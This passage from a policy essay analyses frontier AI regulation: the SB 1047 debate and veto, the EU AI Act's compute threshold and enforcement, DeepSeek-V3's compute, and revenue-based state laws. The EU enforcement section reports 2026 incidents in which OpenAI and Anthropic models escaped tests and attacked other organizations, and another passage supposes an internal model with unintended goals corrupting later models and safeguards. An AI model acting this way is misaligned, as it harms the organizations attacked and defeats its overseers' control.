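| Fine-tunes it for $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | All the duties, as the developer of a new covered model |

The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not cause critical harms. The bill's list of derivatives leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, even though fine-tuning away a model's safeguards usually costs far less. This may have been a drafting slip. The developer would still have had to plan for such changes, because its protocol had to explain how its tests assessed later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

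The start-up would have had none of these duties even if its $5 million model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Whether to regulate models or their uses

In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that a motor manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will put its motor in a bomb. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also objected to holding the original developer liable for misuse. She thought developers couldn't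 predict every use of a model, and expected them to act defensively if they were liable.

The final bill only required developers to take reasonable precautions against a few very severe harms, as Marcus pointed out in reply to Li. It did not require a guarantee or a prediction of every use. The AI company Anthropic (2024) answered the motor analogy more directly in a July 2024 letter. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help with an attack, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

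Developers have some of this control, but people regularly find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can try to train the refusals away. A duty of reasonable care suits partial control better than Ng's exemption or strict liability.

Rules on use work well for Ng's examples, deepfake pornography and fake product reviews, because officials can often identify the person responsible and each offence is small enough to punish afterwards. They work less well for the harms SB 1047 covered. Building a biological weapon is already a crime, and a further penalty for using AI would hardly deter someone planning mass murder. When a model acts with little oversight, there may be no user at fault. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that if companies are allowed to develop systems unsafely, nobody can enforce later limits on what users do with them, let alone on what the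 systems do.

Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill's supporters answered that other bills could deal with other risks. This was a realistic answer, since Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto.

### Open models and research

The most heated dispute was over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Li warned that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would not build on a model that somebody might shut down. She thought it would hurt universities most, since students and academics rely on open models. Ng added that outside researchers need open models to find safety problems, and that some companies selling closed models had lobbied for regulation to hold back their free competitors.

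Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, an exception meant for open-source developers. The bill's final text supports him. Fortune, which published both his article and Li's, disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, noted that Fortune did not mention Li's billion-dollar AI start-up, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed.

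The shutdown exception does not fully answer the concern about open models, though. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, but the bill still required it to take reasonable care that the model and its derivatives did not cause a critical harm. If a model could help kill many people once someone removed its safeguards, its developer might have had no lawful way to release it openly. Bengio accepted this, writing that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. The underlying disagreement was therefore whether a company should be allowed to irreversibly release a model that could do such damage.

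The bill would not have covered existing open models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, probably the most compute-intensive of them at the time, was well below the threshold. Li warned that universities could fall under the bill if public investment in academic AI grew, but a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model. The bill also defined developers as only private people and organizations, so it probably excluded the University of California, though not Stanford.

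Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed regulating AI research and development at all. The Nation (2024) quoted a comment in which he wrote that without open-source AI, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die". According to VentureBeat, he also accused many of the bill's supporters of having a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do and of underestimating how hard the next steps would be. He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, who had just endorsed a letter supporting the bill from more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

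LeCun was right that SB 1047 regulated research, since several duties applied before training began. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on his forecast that dangerous capabilities were far away. If he was right, developers would have spent money on protocols and audits that protected nobody, but if such capabilities were close, regulating only finished products would have been too late. Hinton admitted that 40 years earlier nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He reached the opposite conclusion from LeCun and wanted "legislation with real teeth".

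### State law or federal law

OpenAI (2024) objected for a different reason. In a letter to Wiener, it argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and federal agencies have the relevant experts, while states could deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring. It also predicted that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies would leave California. Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported.

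Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He said it was a "tired argument" that companies would leave California, because the bill applied to anyone who offered a covered model to Californians, wherever they were based. He would have supported a federal law, but West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports his view that Congress had been slow to regulate technology and that California had to lead in the meantime.

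OpenAI was right that the federal government had more of the relevant expertise, which is a reason to prefer a federal law to a state law. But no such federal law was close to passing. SB 1047 also would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so it would not have prevented Congress from setting a national rule later.

### Anthropic's qualified support

Anthropic's July letter opposed the bill as it then stood. That version would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue safety guidance, and let the state seek large penalties from a company whose safety protocol was inadequate, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic said that AI safety was a young field in which researchers were still working out best practices, and that officials might be wrong about what worked. It had revised its own safety policy for months, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy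 to a product.

Anthropic wanted the state to require a published protocol without prescribing its contents. Before any harm, the state would mostly enforce honesty. If a catastrophe occurred and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. Like liability in general, this plan is weak against the largest disasters, because a fine can't undo mass casualties and a state that waits for the harm can no longer prevent it.

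Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. They dropped the proposed division and limited the fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. In August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The company still disliked the binding rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred.

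The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, had called the bill's requirements "premature". Anthropic also gave a good answer to this objection in its August letter. It agreed that immature science was a reason not to write detailed rules too early, but said it was also a reason to make companies invest in the science. The bill would do this by requiring a protocol and having courts take its quality into account. Anthropic thought that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

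### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so.

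Newsom objected to the feature that Wiener and his supporters advertised most, that start-ups had nothing to fear. He was right that small models can be dangerous. A model trained on biological data might help to design a pathogen even if its training took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a chatbot. Biden's executive order accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. OpenAI's release of o1-mini, about two weeks before the veto, also showed that size is a poor guide to ability. The state agency could not have corrected the problem, because it could lower the compute threshold but not the $100 million spending threshold.

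If small and large models are both dangerous, the natural response is to cover more models, for instance by adding a lower threshold for biology, not to exempt the large ones. To justify a veto on this ground, Newsom needed a reason to think that a law covering only large models would be worse than no law.

A false sense of security could be such a reason, but only if people relaxed so much that they lost more protection than the law provided. Newsom gave no evidence of this. Aviation authorities apply stricter rules to airliners than to private planes, and hardly anyone concludes that private planes can't crash. Developers might also have kept their models just under the $100 million threshold. But a company that could get the same abilities for less would want to do so anyway to save money, and one that could not would have had to accept a weaker model.

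Newsom also worried about innovation, but covering small models would have placed new costs on the companies and universities that Li wanted to protect. In his office's press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

The two criticisms are consistent if Newsom wanted a rule based on risk, which would cover a dangerous small model and exempt a harmless large one. He wrote that the key question was whether to use cost and computation or the system's "actual risks". But nobody knows a model's risks until someone has tested it, and SB 1047's first duties came before training. Requiring every developer to test every model would be expensive, so legislators need a rough way to decide who must test. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve this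 purpose. SB 1047 came close to their approach, because its threshold determined who had to look for dangers and the safeguards then depended on what those developers found.

For the same reason, Newsom exaggerated when he wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill required one protocol for each model, whether customers used it to summarize emails or to run a power station. Newsom wanted the law's requirements to reflect whether a system was working in a high-risk setting or making critical decisions. Such a law would help with a small model that makes mistakes in a hospital, but it would do little to stop someone from using a general chatbot at home to plan an attack.

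Newsom's remaining reason was a lack of evidence. He would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This was a milder objection than the prematurity argument because he wanted data, not a finished safety theory, but he did not say how much data would be enough. The vetoed bill would have produced some of that data by requiring every developer of a covered model to test for the most serious harms and keep results that others could check. Newsom instead asked a group of academics, including Li, to study the risks. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025, and later that year he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

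## The European Union's compute threshold and the developers who fall below it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be as dangerous as large ones. The European Union's AI Act, which had become law two months earlier, has a similar gap because it places its heaviest duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, and the Act has no spending test. But unlike SB 1047, the Act allows European officials to add a model that falls below the threshold and allows a developer to argue that a model above it should be exempt.

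### Which models carry the extra duties

The extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined in the Act as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

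A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives it two weeks to notify, starting when the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a failed argument doesn't delay them. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 112* explains that developers allocate computing power in advance, so the two weeks will often start before training ends.

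The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, tested capabilities and the number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

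The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. This produces three levels of duty:

| Training compute | Example | What the developer must normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 | A small specialized model | Nothing under these rules |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3 | Write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
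| Above 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | All of that, and also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

*Article 53* exempts developers of some open-source models from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers based outside the EU have the same duties once they offer a model there.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider with their own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily takes on all the systemic-risk duties. A person who only trains a model to stop refusing requests and publishes the result usually has no duties as a provider.

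The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. As the best models improve, an older one may stop being among them, even though it can do as much damage as before. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defends a moving standard partly on the ground that society may adapt to more capable models. That is plausible for some cyberattacks, because programmers can repair the flaws a model exploits, but less plausible for biological weapons, because better models elsewhere don't make people immune to a pathogen.

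### The duties and the Code of Practice

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against attack. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before training or release, so this is not prior authorization.

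Legislators wrote the duties in Article 55 without a workable theory of AI safety. The article requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", so developers must do more as the science improves. This avoids a main objection to regulating early, which is that the law would fix today's methods in place. But if the best available tests can't detect what goals a model has, a developer can run all of them, comply with the law and still release a dangerous model.

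Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. It commits them to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This restricts development, although each company sets its own criteria and judges whether it has met them. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the law requires "without undue delay". For example, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical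 infrastructure.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law, and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

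### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order corrective measures, and the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. In September, a Commission spokesman said officials could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

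The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, and describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Several Chinese companies also received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

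On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions cover how many incidents happened, which of them affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By mid-October it had not established any breach of the Act, and in November Virkkunen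 still described a formal investigation as a possible later step.

The incidents exposed a legal problem for any attempt to regulate development through a market law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if the escape affects the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the dispute the first enforcement test of the rules.

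Each side can cite the text. Article 55 requires developers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which makes little sense if development is entirely outside the law. But this duty applies to the provider of a model with systemic risk, and a model that its developer never releases may not qualify. The guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service for customers. A company that uses an unreleased model only for its own AI research has a better argument that the rules don't apply, although this kind of use could lead to recursive self-improvement.

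Enforcement also depends on what officials can check. In 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report discussed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers themselves declare, including their compute figures. If nobody verifies those figures, a developer could understate its compute to appear below the threshold.

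### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek didn't need to understate anything. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3 as an open model. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the EU's threshold, so even the 30% error that the Commission allows would not bring it up to the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold, but would count operations the chips never performed.

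DeepSeek's technical report allows a rough check of the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It gives 2.66 million hours of chip time for the main training run, or about 9.6 × 10^9 seconds. At that total, each chip would have averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly a third of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large training run. To reach 10^25 operations in the same time, the chips would have had to average slightly more than their rated 16-bit speed. This was physically possible, because DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, but it would have been extraordinarily efficient. The check assumes that DeepSeek reported its hours honestly.

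Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before DeepSeek released V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two models scored about the same on a broad exam of general knowledge, and V3 did better on hard science questions (59% to 51%) and competition mathematics (90% to 74%). Yet the Act presumes systemic risk for Llama, which took more than ten times as much compute to train, and not for V3. Kimi K2, which another Chinese company, Moonshot, released in July 2025, also falls below the threshold. It has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations.

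These examples show that the 10^25 threshold failed to separate models by ability, which is what the Act uses it for. They don't show that V3 or Kimi K2 was dangerous, because high scores in mathematics are weak evidence that a model could help someone build weapons. Llama 3.1 405B may not have deserved the presumption either. The law firm Pinsent Masons published an argument that regulators should respond to DeepSeek by adjusting the threshold and adding benchmarks, both of which Article 51 allows.

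### How quickly others catch up

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It combined the results of many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long an open model takes to match a closed model's score. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The institute's estimate is more useful here because cyberattacks are among the harms these laws are meant to prevent.

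Both figures may understate the real lag. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and a model that matches a rival's score may still be worse at a long, messy task. A lag measured from the closed model's release also leaves out the months when only the company had access to it. And a short lag on cyber tasks is weak evidence of a short lag in biology.

An open model isn't necessarily below the threshold, as Llama 3.1 405B shows. For the law, the more relevant measure is how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the time for a tenfold fall is

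t = ln 10 ÷ ln g years.

Estimates of g differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which compares models across many tests, found about sixfold. Aaron Scher's 2025 LessWrong post found 16-fold to 60-fold by looking at the models that used the least compute to match an existing level of ability.

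Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train. The last column shows how many operations another developer would need to train a model with the same ability six months later.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.1 × 10^25 |
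| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The follower would still be above 10^25 operations after six months at every rate, but could get below that threshold in about seven months at the fastest rate and 25 months at the slowest. If the first model takes 5 × 10^26 operations, getting below the threshold would take about 11 months at the fastest rate and three and a half years at the slowest.

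The three sources measure different things, so their estimates shouldn't be averaged. Ho and colleagues' first estimate mainly captures better ways to train a model from scratch. Scher's includes what followers can copy from the leaders, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. But he called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes, and the model that reaches a score with the least compute may have been trained specifically for that test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the historical gain appears only at large scale, so small developers may have benefited less than the averages suggest. Individual models can also exceed all these rates, as V3 did against Llama, though Meta had chosen a simple design over an efficient one.

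### What training compute leaves out

Less training can now produce more ability partly because developers get the ability in other ways. One is to let the model reason at length before it answers, as OpenAI did with o1. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a 500-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations, while 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about 1.5 × 10^15, or 40 times as many. None of this computation counts toward the threshold, because it happens after training.

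Training after the main run counts toward the threshold, but it can add a lot of ability for little compute. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons before answering. By the company's figures, this took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total. V3 solved 39% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and R1 solved 80%. Some of that gain came from R1's longer answers, but DeepSeek needed the extra training to make the long answers useful. The combined training compute stayed far below the 10^25 threshold.

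OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice at a larger scale. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable. Both models probably exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but a regulator who ranked them by compute would have placed the less capable model first.

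A third method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a better one. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models from other companies on them. One with 7 billion parameters solved 56% of the same competition problems, more than V3. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 47% after reinforcement learning alone and 73% after distillation from R1. The Commission sensibly excludes the parent model's training compute from a distilled model's total, because otherwise every distilled model would have a huge total. But this lets a developer gain some of the abilities of a model that took far more compute to train without taking on its legal status.

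### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this if they want only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. Compute is known before training, unlike benchmark results. A spending or revenue test, like those in some American state laws, can also apply before training, but it would miss a model that was cheap to train, such as V3, unless its developer had enough other spending or revenue to meet the test.

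The threshold is also likely to cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability, because the leaders usually train with far more than 10^25 operations. It is less likely to cover developers who reach that ability later with less compute, but officials can use the leaders' tests to learn what to look for in those models. On the figures above, officials would have between seven months and three and a half years to act, though V3 shows they could have less. In that time, the Commission could designate the later developers, companies could repair software and governments could prepare for other kinds of attack.

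That plan depends on officials using the time. By July 2025 France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to relieve their own companies, and experts including Bengio supported revising it (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). In October the EU's research centre published six studies, including one on compute thresholds (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to a change. The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review in May 2026, and the official text still gave 10^25 in late July. If the compute needed to reach a given capability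 was falling sixfold a year, a developer could by then match a July 2025 model with a sixth of the compute.

People who call the threshold outdated disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The case for raising it is that the leading developers use more compute every year, so 10^25 now covers many models that are far from the most advanced. But developers also need less and less compute to reach any given level of ability, which is a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10^26 would spare developers of mediocre models needless work, but it would also make it easier to train a dangerous model below the line. No single number solves both problems. The Commission could raise the threshold and designate dangerous models below it, but it would then have to test models that nobody has to notify it about. A Commission note from early 2026 made the threshold review a priority and postponed work on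 the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If those are the criteria for designation, the Commission postponed work on the part of the law best suited to a model like V3.

Designation works best before a developer publishes a model's parameters. Afterwards, the Commission can fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model, but it can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded, and a company with no business in Europe may not pay the fine. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission may first learn of the model when its parameters are published.

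Despite these gaps, regulators enforcing the AI Act may learn most of what they need from the leading developers. But a ban that used the same compute threshold, as one American bill on superintelligence does, would also need to stop the developers that follow them.

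## State laws that bind developers by revenue

SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act identify developers by the computation used to train a model. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that also consider a developer's revenue. All three use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but most of their duties apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

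### The argument for regulating the company

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up the first stage of training, a government could follow the leading companies by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict the next model's capabilities. Reasoning models such as o1 and cheaply trained models such as DeepSeek-V3 have weakened the link between training compute and capability.

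Compute may also become harder to count. CSET calls it relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases in which it is unclear what to include. One is whether to count repeated operations twice when a developer restarts a crashed training run from a saved copy. Another is whether all customer use counts as training if the model keeps learning during that use. A covered model might also invent a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a second model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators can answer such questions, but states may answer them differently, so one state's law could cover a model that a similar law in another state exempts.

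Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that much of the risk comes from the company's activities as a whole. A developer can let a foreign government steal a dangerous algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, without any fault in a model. It can also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets or monitor its own security. If that model has goals its developer did not intend, it can corrupt later models and the safeguards around them. Combining models can also create danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent without access to secret biological data, and a much weaker model at the same company that was trained on it. A rule that only requires each model to be examined separately could miss the danger of combining them.

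One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual products is that developers are more like banks than drug companies. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so officials can approve one product at a time. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system is closer to the financial product, because its safety depends on the developer continuing to monitor it and respond to new attacks. The comparison works less well for open models, since their developers cannot monitor or repair the copies that other people run.

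Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a rule that requires a report on every new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it is training, storing or using. It would also report important decisions made between those dates.

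Their sample threshold of $1 billion a year includes planned spending, so a new company could come under the law before it trained a model. They also mention other options, such as counting only spending on compute or covering a company that exceeds either of two thresholds.

They expect that a company splitting its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the law would be easy to spot, because so few companies are near the frontier. They think regulating the leaders would no longer be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller firms, but would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose their own risks. They also favour heavy investment in protecting infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

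### From computing costs to revenue

California was the first state to use the revenue threshold. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature wants to follow the frontier of AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It concedes that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

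Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it did not cover smaller models, and that objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53. SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold, and a company can spend far more than $100 million on training without having $500 million of revenue. But SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers. It has no general duty of reasonable care and does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

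New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers of frontier models that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's wording also replaced much of the rest of the act.

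Revenue is easier for a regulator to use than research spending, because companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes. To apply Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, a regulator would have to decide which projects were aimed at general AI. Revenue also reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance. But revenue measures what a company sells, and the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe can arise before it sells anything.

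### What the three laws require

All three laws define two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold.

The laws are about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

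A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing these risks. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft and handles the risks of using its models internally. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

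| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue trigger | Main duties of large developers | Incident deadlines | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million, including affiliates | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk assessments with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
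| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Same | Same | As in California, but with no whistleblower rules; also register every two years and help pay for the new state office | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Illinois SB 315, with registration from 2027 and frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same | Same | As in California; also register every year, help pay for administration and hire an independent auditor every year | Same as New York | Same as New York |

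New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration. To register, a company only has to identify itself, its owners and its contacts, and pay its share of the costs. Neither law lets officials refuse a registration because a model is unsafe, so neither requires prior authorization.

The laws differ in how easily officials can change them. New York's office can write regulations and may consider further reporting duties. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticizes SB 53 for requiring only this annual review, and wants Congress to have a federal agency define frontier models by their capabilities.

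Illinois's annual audit requirement is the first of its kind, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to give the new auditing profession time to grow. California later dropped the requirement. Illinois legislators postponed theirs from 2027 to 2028. They also clarified the auditors' qualifications and tasks after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station.

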